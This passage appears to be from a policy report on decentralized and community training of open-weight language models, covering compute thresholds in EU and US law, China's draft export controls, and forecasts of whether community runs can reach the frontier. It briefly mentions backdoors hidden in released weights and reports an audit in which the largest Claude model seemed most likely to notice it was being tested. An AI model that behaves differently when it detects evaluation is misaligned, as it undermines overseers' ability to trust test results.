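Someone harmed by a community model would probably first hold responsible whoever offered it to the public, and then whoever organized the training. Both are usually easy to find for current models. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis are named organizations with staff and investors. Their contributors are harder to identify, but a person who processed some of the text that someone else chose bears little obvious blame unless they cheated.

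Special AI laws apply to these runs only in part, because most of their duties depend on how much computation a developer used.

| Rule | Threshold | Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1/21 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 1/208 |

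The European Commission set the lowest threshold in guidelines it published in 2025. Among the decentralized pretraining runs, Covenant-72B and Consilience exceed it, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below it. Developers who offer a model above the threshold in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text, among other duties. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork but not from these two duties. A group that modifies an existing model normally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, so most community fine-tuning would not make a group responsible as a provider.

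Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were likely above 10²³ FLOP, so the rule covers many ordinary models. The EU's stricter systemic-risk rules require developers to test for serious dangers and report serious incidents. A run would need 21 times Covenant-72B's computation to reach the threshold for those rules.

Community runs are even further from the thresholds in state laws. California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, about five times what Prime Intellect reports. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. Ordinary law still applies below these thresholds, so a group of any size can be sued if it uses its model for fraud or defamation.

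Under the European guidelines, if a consortium develops a model and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself. This fits all the runs so far, because each had an obvious coordinator. It would fit a network without a coordinator much less well, and Bittensor's founders want to move toward one. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, Steeves plans to dissolve the Opentensor Foundation after moving its remaining functions into the network's own rules. A regulator or an injured person could then still pursue the team behind a particular subnet, but might find nobody who is both legally responsible for the whole network and able to change it.

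## What would remain if companies stopped releasing weights

Like communities, governments that want their own language models often depend on weights released by companies. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 projects to build such models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 build on released weights and 4 do both. More than half of these 40 would have to change their plans if companies stopped releasing weights.

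### Open weights at the end of 2026

Open models came close to the best closed ones in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for frontend coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

One ranking is weak evidence about other skills, and open models were still behind across many tasks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put their performance about 15 percent below that of closed models. Epoch AI measured the lag in time, and estimated in late 2025 that open models took about three months on average to catch up. The time lag is more useful for planning, since a community can use it to estimate how long it will wait for a skill that companies already sell. But both figures cover only models that the public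 can use, and companies usually have stronger ones in testing.

The supply of open models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. Some of them kept new models closed in spring 2026, and in May *Open weights are quietly closing up* (2026) questioned whether people could still take competitive open models for granted. Releases that summer eased the worry, but talks in Beijing revived it. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that since June officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

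In a speech on July 17, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

A partial answer came on October 16, when two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that companies had to register certain transfers from that day, while the ministries took comments on the draft until November 15. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, set out how the commerce ministry would treat the different ways in which a model can leave the country:

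| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | outside the controls |
| Through weights or papers that are already public | outside the controls |
| Through a new open release | license, granted almost at once |
| Installed on the company's own cloud abroad | license, which can be automatic |
| Installed on other servers abroad | ordinary license |

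The draft does not specify how capable a model must be to be restricted. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the threshold would be 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten best models. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. Its published weights would be exempt, but a successor of the same size would need a license.

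Open releases continued under the temporary rules. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to Chinese state television said on October 22 that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as downloadable the same day.

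As written, the draft would hardly slow open releases. But a government that grants licenses automatically can later stop granting them, and by then it will have a register of who publishes what. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) makes this point. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights.

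The draft's ban on AI technology for generating malicious code could matter sooner. The quick licenses for open releases cover only restricted technologies, so they would not apply to a prohibited one. Officials might interpret the ban to include a general model that is very good at hacking.

In the United States, people disagree about whether the law should restrict open weights at all. Supporters of restriction argue that nobody can recall published weights or stop people from removing a model's safeguards. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, replies that open-source software became a shared foundation for American technology and that open models can do the same. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalizing open models would let other countries take the lead in them.

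Anthropic worries that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. It says this danger doesn't depend on whether weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. If that is right, the military argument gives no special reason to ban open weights. Openness does matter for a different danger, which is that criminals could download a model and strip out its safeguards.

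### If companies withhold only their strongest models

The most likely change is that companies keep their best models private and continue to publish smaller or older ones, as some already do. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a service while releasing the weights of smaller Qwen models, and Google sells access to Gemini but publishes Gemma. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to become closed as well.

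Most communities would notice little at first, because the strongest open models are already too big for them. At 2 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 needs

2.8 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

of memory, which is about what four servers with eight B200 chips each can hold. Rounding the weights to 4 bits brings this down to 1.4 terabytes, so the model would fill one whole server with no room left to work in. Training all the weights at 16 bytes per parameter would take about 32 servers. People can get by with less by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, but they still have to load the full model.

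A group with a gaming graphics card uses models of a few billion parameters. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep publishing models of that size, since free small models bring in customers for the large ones. The small models would probably keep improving, because companies train them partly on the large models' answers. This training also passes on the large models' preferences, and outsiders could no longer examine the large models' weights to see what those preferences were.

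Universities, governments and the companies that host open models for others would lose more, because they can afford the servers to run large models. They would have to choose between an old large model and a new small one, and neither may be good enough for a national health service that wants a model to read long patient records.

Such groups could still pay for answers from a closed model and train their own model on them. The Chinese draft does not restrict access through APIs, so this would remain possible even under strict controls on weights. But companies' terms commonly forbid using a model's answers to build competing models, and a company can cut off a customer at any time. A community that relied on this would depend on companies about as much as it does now, and would be left with less if a company changed its mind.

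### If companies stop releasing altogether

Models that had already been released would remain available, because thousands of people hold copies and even Kimi K3 fits on one large hard drive. The last good open model would therefore become the starting point for almost everyone.

Further training on it would be cheap compared with a new run. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so training it on another 100 billion tokens would take

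6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ ≈ 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 0.6 percent of its original pretraining. The Covenant-72B network used some sixty times as much. Memory is the harder requirement. At 16 bytes per parameter, Trinity Large takes 6.4 terabytes, so a group would have to rent about five B200 servers in one place, but only for a matter of days or weeks.

For most communities, 100 billion tokens is enough text to teach the model a language it handles badly, update its knowledge, or train it on examples of good behavior like those Tice and colleagues used. The main technical risk is that a model forgets old skills while it learns from new text. Developers limit this by mixing in some of the original training text, but most companies that publish weights keep that text private, so a community would have to guess at a substitute.

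There are a few things worth doing before the supply stops:

- Save base models as well as assistants. A finished assistant may be harder to retrain, as Prime Intellect suspected of QwQ-32B. Some companies publish only the finished assistant, which makes the base models that do exist more valuable.
- Keep the software that runs the model, along with the tokenizer, the license and a digital fingerprint of every file. Weights from an unknown source could contain a backdoor, and a fingerprint published at the time of release shows whether anyone has changed them.
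- Keep copies outside the big hosting sites. Most people download weights from Hugging Face, which is one company under one country's laws.

One advantage of an old model is that researchers have had time to study it. If a released model has a political slant or a hidden trigger, somebody is more likely to have found it after three years than after three weeks. For a community that cares more about trust than capability, a well-studied model from 2026 might still be the better choice in 2029.

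But frontier models would keep improving. A search tool or further training on new text can fix a model's outdated facts, but neither would have turned Llama 2 into the much stronger Llama 3.1.

How much the loss of new weights matters depends on what the model is for. A tutor that explains fractions well in 2026 will explain them just as well in 2030, so a school can keep using it. A model that protects its users from fraud becomes less effective if criminals use newer models. Communities that compete with outsiders for jobs or readers are in a similar position.

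At some point a new model trained in the open would overtake the models companies had already released. Until then, a group with a small budget would do better to keep improving an old model than to train a new one, unless it wants to control the pretraining text.

### If governments ban distribution

A ban on open-weight models would hurt communities much more than a halt in releases, because it could cover the weights people already have and those they train themselves. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what such a ban would look like and whether a government could carry it out.

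A law against publishing weights would bind developers in the country that passed it. If only the United States passed one, American companies and nonprofits would have to stop releasing models, while people elsewhere would keep downloading Chinese ones. To keep Chinese models out, the law would also have to cover downloading, hosting or use. The Chinese draft is much narrower than this and explicitly exempts technology that is already public.

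Once a model's weights are released, nobody can collect every copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Hosting sites and cloud companies are obvious candidates, since there are few of them and they obey the law. A ban enforced there would have little effect on a hobbyist with a copy on a hard drive. It would stop a school board, which cannot use an illegal model in its classrooms, and almost anyone who needs to rent a server.

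Such a law would also directly restrict most decentralized training. The Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-2 runs put the full weights on strangers' machines. If handing over weights were illegal, neither method would be legal with open participation, even if the organizers never published the result.

Splitting the model, as Pluralis did, would avoid this. Long's proposed network, in which nobody can extract a usable copy, would fit a ban even better. So a ban meant to keep dangerous models under control could push communities toward the design that is hardest to switch off.

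A sensible law would exempt weak models, and any plausible threshold would probably exempt today's community runs. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, about a twenty-eighth of the 2 trillion reported for the Chinese draft, and would rank nowhere near the top ten. But a community would have to stop sharing its model if it became good enough to cross the threshold.

A group could still train a model on its own machines and offer it as a service. Members would have to trust whoever ran the servers, as they do now with a company's model, but they could vote on who ran them.

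### Pretraining on donated and public machines

If communities do need new base models, they could train them on scattered computers. The main alternative is to borrow a large cluster in one place and publish the results, as EleutherAI and BigScience did. Projects of this kind have used more computation than the decentralized runs.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | FLOP by 6ND | Who supplied the machines |
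|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | operators paid in tokens |
| Marin 535B (planned) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | donors |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | the Swiss state |

Marin is an open research lab that began at Stanford University. It publishes its plans, code, data and failed experiments as it works, and outsiders can propose experiments. It is an example of open participation without scattered hardware. *Training Marin 32B* (2025), which Marin's team wrote for the blog of its hardware partner, Google, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that the team trained on Google's AI chips in summer 2025. On most days, one person kept the run going.

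The decentralized runs needed new compression methods, validators and payment rules before training could start. A small team with a reliable cluster can spend its time on the data instead.

Marin's next model is much bigger, a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters. Its training run was due to finish around December 1, 2026, and if it went as planned, it used about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B. The model's exam scores will be a better guide to its ability than this figure, because a mixture of experts that large can hold more knowledge than its computation suggests, and because the planned 18 trillion tokens of training text is more than Meta used for Llama 3.1.

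A model of this type would be very awkward to train over the internet with the methods behind Covenant-72B. Each node would need 8.6 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, or six to seven B200 servers. At Covenant's compression, each message would grow to

535 × 10⁹ × 0.219 bits ≈ 14.6 gigabytes

which is more than seven times as much as for Covenant-72B. Meanwhile each token needs less than a third of the computation, so a node would send about 23 times as much data for the same amount of work. Since many of the best open models are now mixtures of experts, this gives donated clusters a growing advantage, unless decentralized networks learn to spread the experts across nodes efficiently.

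Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with the data recipe and training code. By the 6ND rule, the larger version took 13 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and it was finished half a year earlier. Another project relies on the EU's public machines for a trillion-parameter model. The parameter count alone isn't enough to estimate the computation needed for training, which depends on how many of the parameters each token uses.

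Relying on public or donated machines is risky because their owners may want them back. Public supercomputers also serve climate scientists and physicists, so a project that needs thousands of chips for months to train a language model has to compete with them for time.

Groups that train their own base models could also stop. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, has trained its OLMo models from scratch and published all their data, which let Šekrst trace an assistant's stock phrases to their source. Ai2 has no obligation to continue, and a nonprofit with a fixed budget could easily come to prefer a company's base model to its own, as Nous Research did. If it stopped, the finished OLMo models and their data would stay available, but communities would lose one of the few regular suppliers of base models whose training text anyone can inspect.

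### Who sets the values when somebody else pays

Donors have mostly left these decisions to the people doing the work. Google lent EleutherAI chips, but the volunteers still chose every part of the Pile. Donors exert their influence earlier, when they choose whom to support. A company would probably not lend a thousand chips to a group that openly planned to build a model to help people get around the company's rules, and groups that need chips know this.

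The bigger issue is that outsiders have no vote on what Marin's model should refuse. They can follow and criticize the researchers' decisions, which is more than the decentralized runs offer, and they can use the data and code to train a different version if they find their own donor.

The law has more influence on training when a state pays for it. The Apertus team respected websites' requests not to use their text for AI training, even when a site made the request after its text had been collected. For contested questions, it wrote a charter based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus, and had a language model rate answers by how well they followed it. Swiss voters did not vote on the charter, but they can complain about it to a public university or their member of parliament, and journalists can ask who wrote it.

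However, the value of state funding depends on the state. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a government that paid for a national model could demand something similar without passing a law. Even democratic states tend to build for the majority. The Swiss model covers Romansh because the state recognizes it as one of the country's four national languages, but a minority without such recognition may get nothing.

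Project Tapestry, from the AI Alliance, tries to avoid a single answer by having each partner control the models it makes from a shared base model. The partners build the base together, and each keeps its own data. The Alliance is a group of companies, universities and other organizations that IBM and Meta started in 2023.

A Kenyan newspaper and a Finnish school system, for example, could both join such a project without handing over the newspaper's archive or the pupils' essays. Each could train a copy of the base where its data is stored and share only the changes to the weights, much as nodes do in DiLoCo. This would be a good use of scattered hardware because the purpose would be to leave the data in place rather than to save money on chips. Afterward, the newspaper could make an assistant that discusses politics frankly, and the schools could make one that declines to.

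The partners would still have to agree on the base model's general web text, the filters and the share of training that each partner's data gets. A partner with a hundred times as much text could dominate the rest. How much control over a derivative matters depends on how well values added late in training hold up, and experiments by Minder, Tice and their colleagues gave different results on this.

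Tapestry's arrangement is still better than the other two for groups that expect to disagree. A partner that disagrees with the others can leave with its data and its own version of the model, although it would then need a new source for the next base model. A team that loses its donor has to find another, and a minority that loses an argument with its government has few options.

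## How close communities could get to the frontier

A community that trains its own base model can choose among different goals. It could try to equal the frontier, meaning the strongest models, including those that companies use internally and don't sell. It could accept a fixed delay and try to match the best public model from two years earlier. Or it could aim for a model that does what its members need, such as tutoring pupils or translating a council's letters, regardless of where the frontier is. Those needs change slowly, while the frontier moves every few months, so even a slow group can meet this last goal.

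BigScience met the two-year standard in 2022, when BLOOM matched the original GPT-3. No decentralized run has met it. Covenant-72B took 32 months to catch up with Llama-2-70B, which was never the best public model. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 at about 98 on its index of general ability, which combines many tests. That is level with a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

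### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown 5-fold. The frontier was still about 1,000 times ahead. If both trends continue, the time to catch up is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0

The gap shrinks 4-fold each year, so a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. If decentralized runs grew only 10-fold a year, closing it would take 10 years. If they grew no faster than frontier runs, the gap would never close.

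Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years. The difference is probably due to rounding. Consilience, the largest run Epoch AI counted, was about 1,700 times smaller than xAI's Grok 4, and closing a gap that size would take 5.4 years. Either way, Epoch AI expects that decentralized training will not catch up this decade.

Getting within two years of the frontier is easier. If frontier training runs grow 5-fold a year, those of two years ago used 25 times less computation than today's, so a group has to shrink the gap from 1,000-fold to 25-fold. That takes 2.7 years if decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year and 5.3 years if they grow 10-fold.

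The result depends mostly on the 20-fold figure, which is hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI reports total growth of 600,000-fold since 2020. Dividing the largest runs of 2025 by 600,000 gives a starting point of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one modern datacenter chip can do in under an hour. Growing quickly from there took a few more machines and better software, but growing another 600,000-fold would take more chips than anyone has.

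### What 2026 changed

Decentralized runs have grown much more slowly since then. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP in November 2024, and the record in December 2026 was Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 8-fold growth in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. At 20-fold a year, the record would have reached 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50 times as much.

This trend is unreliable because it rests on a few runs over two years, and one big run could change it. BlockEden has reported plans for a trillion-parameter run on Covenant AI's former subnet. But if community runs keep growing 2.8-fold a year while the frontier grows 5-fold, the gap will widen by a factor of 1.8 each year.

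The amount of compute used to train frontier models has become harder to estimate. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Against that run, the gap is still about 1,000-fold. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

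The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the forecaster Vladimir Nesov says in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models using more compute. He estimates 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the company's next, larger model, though both figures are an outsider's estimates. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the larger model Nesov expects would use about 3,000 times as much. At Epoch AI's growth rates, those gaps would close in 3.8 and 5.8 years, respectively.

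Anthropic used unpublished methods, so a community might need to close a gap larger than 200 to match its result. If those methods are five times as efficient as the published ones, the community would need 200 × 5 = 1,000 times Covenant-72B's computation, the same as the larger gap.

Published methods may also help small groups less than large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts saves almost no compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

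The formula also assumes that the frontier advances through bigger training runs, which may stop being true. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In that case, a decentralized network could eventually match the computation of a frontier run and still produce a much weaker model.

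### How much computing power a network could gather

To judge how far networks could grow, it helps to know how fast they are now. Epoch AI credits Covenant AI's network with an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply far less. One round covered about 199 million tokens and lasted 20 minutes plus 70 seconds, or 1,270 seconds:

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 199 × 10⁶ ÷ 1,270 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

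This speed is a thirteenth of Epoch AI's figure. At Epoch AI's speed, the network would have finished training Covenant-72B in six days instead of roughly 80. Counting every node that submitted work, including those whose work the system didn't use, raises the speed only to about 10¹⁷.

Epoch AI may have used the chips' theoretical speed, though this is a guess. An average of 24.4 nodes with eight B200s each makes 195 chips, and Nvidia rates each chip at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, for a total of 8.8 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI also writes in the same article that the largest networks could grow about 30-fold before reaching Folding@home's peak, which implies a current speed of about 8 × 10¹⁶ and supports the lower figure. With the lower figure, a frontier datacenter at Epoch AI's 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second is about 4,400 times as fast as Covenant AI's network, instead of 300 times.

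Folding@home is Epoch AI's example of what volunteers can do. Running at its peak speed for 100 days would give

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is about the size of the runs for GPT-4 and Llama 3. Long's lower figure for the peak would halve this.

Folding@home's peak came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had an urgent reason to help, and each computer could work on its own piece of a protein simulation without waiting for the others. Pluralis-8B gives a better idea of what training would take. Its roughly 104 nodes together averaged 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so matching Folding@home's peak would take about 28,000 such nodes, far more than the 612 internet addresses from which people asked to join.

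Volunteers would also have to pay for electricity. A gaming card that draws 450 watts continuously uses about 1,100 kilowatt-hours in 100 days, which costs many households a couple of hundred dollars. Volunteer projects may also have to compete with companies that pay gamers for the use of their cards. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a plan to train AI on idle gaming computers and possibly reward their owners. Companies often don't build what they patent, but if one did offer payment, a volunteer project would struggle to compete.

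Epoch AI also uses Bitcoin as a comparison, though its miners are paid. Epoch estimates that their equipment and buildings are worth about $30 billion, by multiplying the network's total speed by one mining company's cost per unit of speed. The same money would buy a gigawatt AI datacenter capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run, six times the size of Grok 4's.

Bitcoin miners have no better use for their machines, but a training network would have to match the market rent for AI chips. Miners also receive coins that people want to own anyway. A network that trains an open model pays with tokens whose value is speculative, because anyone can download the finished model for free. Long's proposal to lock the weights inside the network would solve this, but the model would no longer have open weights.

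The world has enough chips for a community to train a model at the scale of Grok 4. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025 and estimates that five big cloud and internet companies held about 71 percent of global AI computing power. That leaves roughly 4.5 million for everyone else. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000 chips for 100 days, or about 3 percent of those 4.5 million. But a community would have to outbid everyone else who wants the chips, and its competitors are getting richer. The leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the world total. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter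 of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more computation than today, and that fast growth could therefore last 3 to 6 years. The arithmetic seems to be off. At 20-fold growth a year, runs would use up that room in

ln(50) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 1.3 years to ln(5,000) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years

The longer times fit a growth rate of 4, which is how fast decentralized runs were gaining on the frontier, rather than the runs' own 20-fold growth. Epoch AI's limits therefore suggest that the 20-fold growth would end well before a network caught up.

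### When a new model would beat the last released one

If companies stopped releasing weights, a run from scratch would be worthwhile mainly once it could beat the last good open model. Suppose the last release uses 95 billion parameters for each token, and assume its maker trained it on 30 trillion tokens. That takes

6 × 95 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or 36 times as much as Covenant-72B. The table shows how long decentralized runs would need to reach this size at three growth rates, the slowest being their actual growth since INTELLECT-1.

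| Assumption | Computation, compared with Covenant-72B | Years at 20-fold growth | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 2.8-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 billion parameters per token, 30 trillion tokens | 36 times | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Last release is only as big as Trinity Large | 2.8 times | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining | 72 times | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
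| Sixfold loss from using 10,000 nodes | 216 times | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year | 36 times at first | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Better methods make a big difference at slow growth rates, so communities have a strong interest in whether researchers keep publishing them. Publication may not continue, because companies that stop releasing weights would probably stop publishing their methods too.

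A community run has to beat the last model that companies release. If they keep releasing models until 2029, each several times larger than the one before, it has to beat the 2029 model. That model will also keep getting better after its release, because post-training can evidently get a lot more out of a base model whose text prediction hasn't improved. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pretraining loss, yet 机器之心 reports that they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Communities could make similar gains with an abandoned base model, and a new base model would then have to beat the improved version.

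Some open models are already strong. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A model pretrained from scratch would have to be very good for anyone with access to GLM-5.3 to choose it for its ability.

The gap looks less daunting in terms of money. Covenant-72B took about 260,000 chip-hours on B200s. A run with 36 times as much compute would take 9.4 million chip-hours and cost about $28 million, assuming a rent of $3 per chip-hour. Around 4,000 B200s in one building could finish it in 100 days. Prices may fall further, since the AI company Mirendil has reportedly made a base model for under $10 million, although the price alone doesn't show how good the model is.

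This budget is plausible for a university consortium or a small country. The Swiss training run for Apertus 70B already used more than a third as much computation. So if companies stopped releasing weights, a model trained on a public cluster would probably surpass their last release before one trained on a decentralized network did.

### What computation leaves out

The final training run is a small part of what frontier companies spend on computing. On the same assumptions about price and speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170 million, while Anthropic now spends almost $40 billion a year on computing. Much of that goes to serving customers, but a lot goes to research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher at Epoch AI who says companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training recipes work. A community that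 can afford only the final run has to rely on published recipes or guess.

Pretraining figures leave out the resources needed for reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on this later stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but 机器之心 gives its score on Anthropic's index as 137, against 149 for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect's public site lists a similar number, but a community would have to build the ones that reflect its own values.

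A group that skips expensive pretraining and instead does more reinforcement learning on a weak base model could end up with a model that behaves less reliably. Four Claude models went through post-training at the same time, and an automated audit gave the smallest a misbehavior score of 3.19 and the largest 2.67. Kaplan treats this as only early evidence, partly because the largest model seemed the most likely to notice that it was being tested. A flawed scoring program also does more damage the longer reinforcement learning lasts.

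Pretraining still matters at the frontier too. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points to OpenAI's newly published loss figures, which kept falling through 2026. The figures are dated but don't include the computation used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

Communities would also need more training text. The model in the overtaking example needs 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as FineWeb contains, and FineWeb-Edu has only 1.3 trillion. A community could repeat its best text, add code and other languages, or generate more text with a model. Testing each option takes skilled people.

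AI is also speeding up the companies' own research. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. According to 机器之心, METR found in a separate analysis that month that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, although progress in general ability had not sped up as much.

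The companies design their next models with the help of internal models that nobody outside can use. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A community two years behind the public frontier would be even further behind these internal models. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger. Communities would benefit from that research only if companies published or sold it.

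Linking distant sites also helps the largest companies, so frontier runs could become much larger too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that a company with 10 gigawatts of linked datacenters could do a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, which is 100 times the training compute of Grok 4 and about 100,000 times that of Covenant-72B.

### The case for optimism

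In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (July 2026), Jake Brukhman argued that a network of independent contributors was closing the gap faster than either the United States or China, and might eventually win. Brukhman says that roughly 80 percent of American AI startups build on China's open models, and that decentralized training can solve an economic problem facing China's open-source developers. Brukhman runs CoinFund, an investment firm that, as the article discloses, has stakes in decentralized AI companies.

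Brukhman bases the claim on growth rates published by Epoch AI, which supported it up to 2025, but the record since INTELLECT-1 does not support it. The networks' models are also not "frontier-scale", since the largest was trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4.

Brukhman makes a better argument for specialized models. A model for one field or set of tasks doesn't have to know everything, as Ramp's spreadsheet model shows. Ramp succeeded by training for a narrow job, which needs neither a token network nor a new base model. Still, its success supports the idea that a community can get what it needs without matching the frontier.

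Epoch AI's optimism is more limited. It thinks internet speeds won't stop networks from training much larger models, and expects better hardware and methods to keep those models from falling too far behind the frontier. This seems right about the technology, but the bigger obstacle is that nobody has found a reason for thousands of chip owners to keep supplying computing power for an open model when other customers pay more.

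### Odds for 2028 and 2030

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates. They cover models that a community group pretrains from scratch, and each date refers to the end of that year. "Scattered machines" means a network of computers with different owners, and "one cluster" means donated or public machines like those used to train Marin and Apertus.

| Target | Scattered machines, 2028 | Scattered machines, 2030 | One cluster, 2028 | One cluster, 2030 |
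|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the frontier | under 1% | 1–3% | under 1% | 1–4% |
| At most two years behind the best public model | 2–6% | 4–12% | 10–25% | 12–30% |
| Good enough for everyday uses | 50–75% | 65–90% | 90–97% | 95–99% |

A community network is very unlikely to match the frontier because it would have to grow hundreds of times larger and also discover what companies keep secret. A long halt in frontier development would help, but a halt strict enough to stop the companies would probably cover large networks too.

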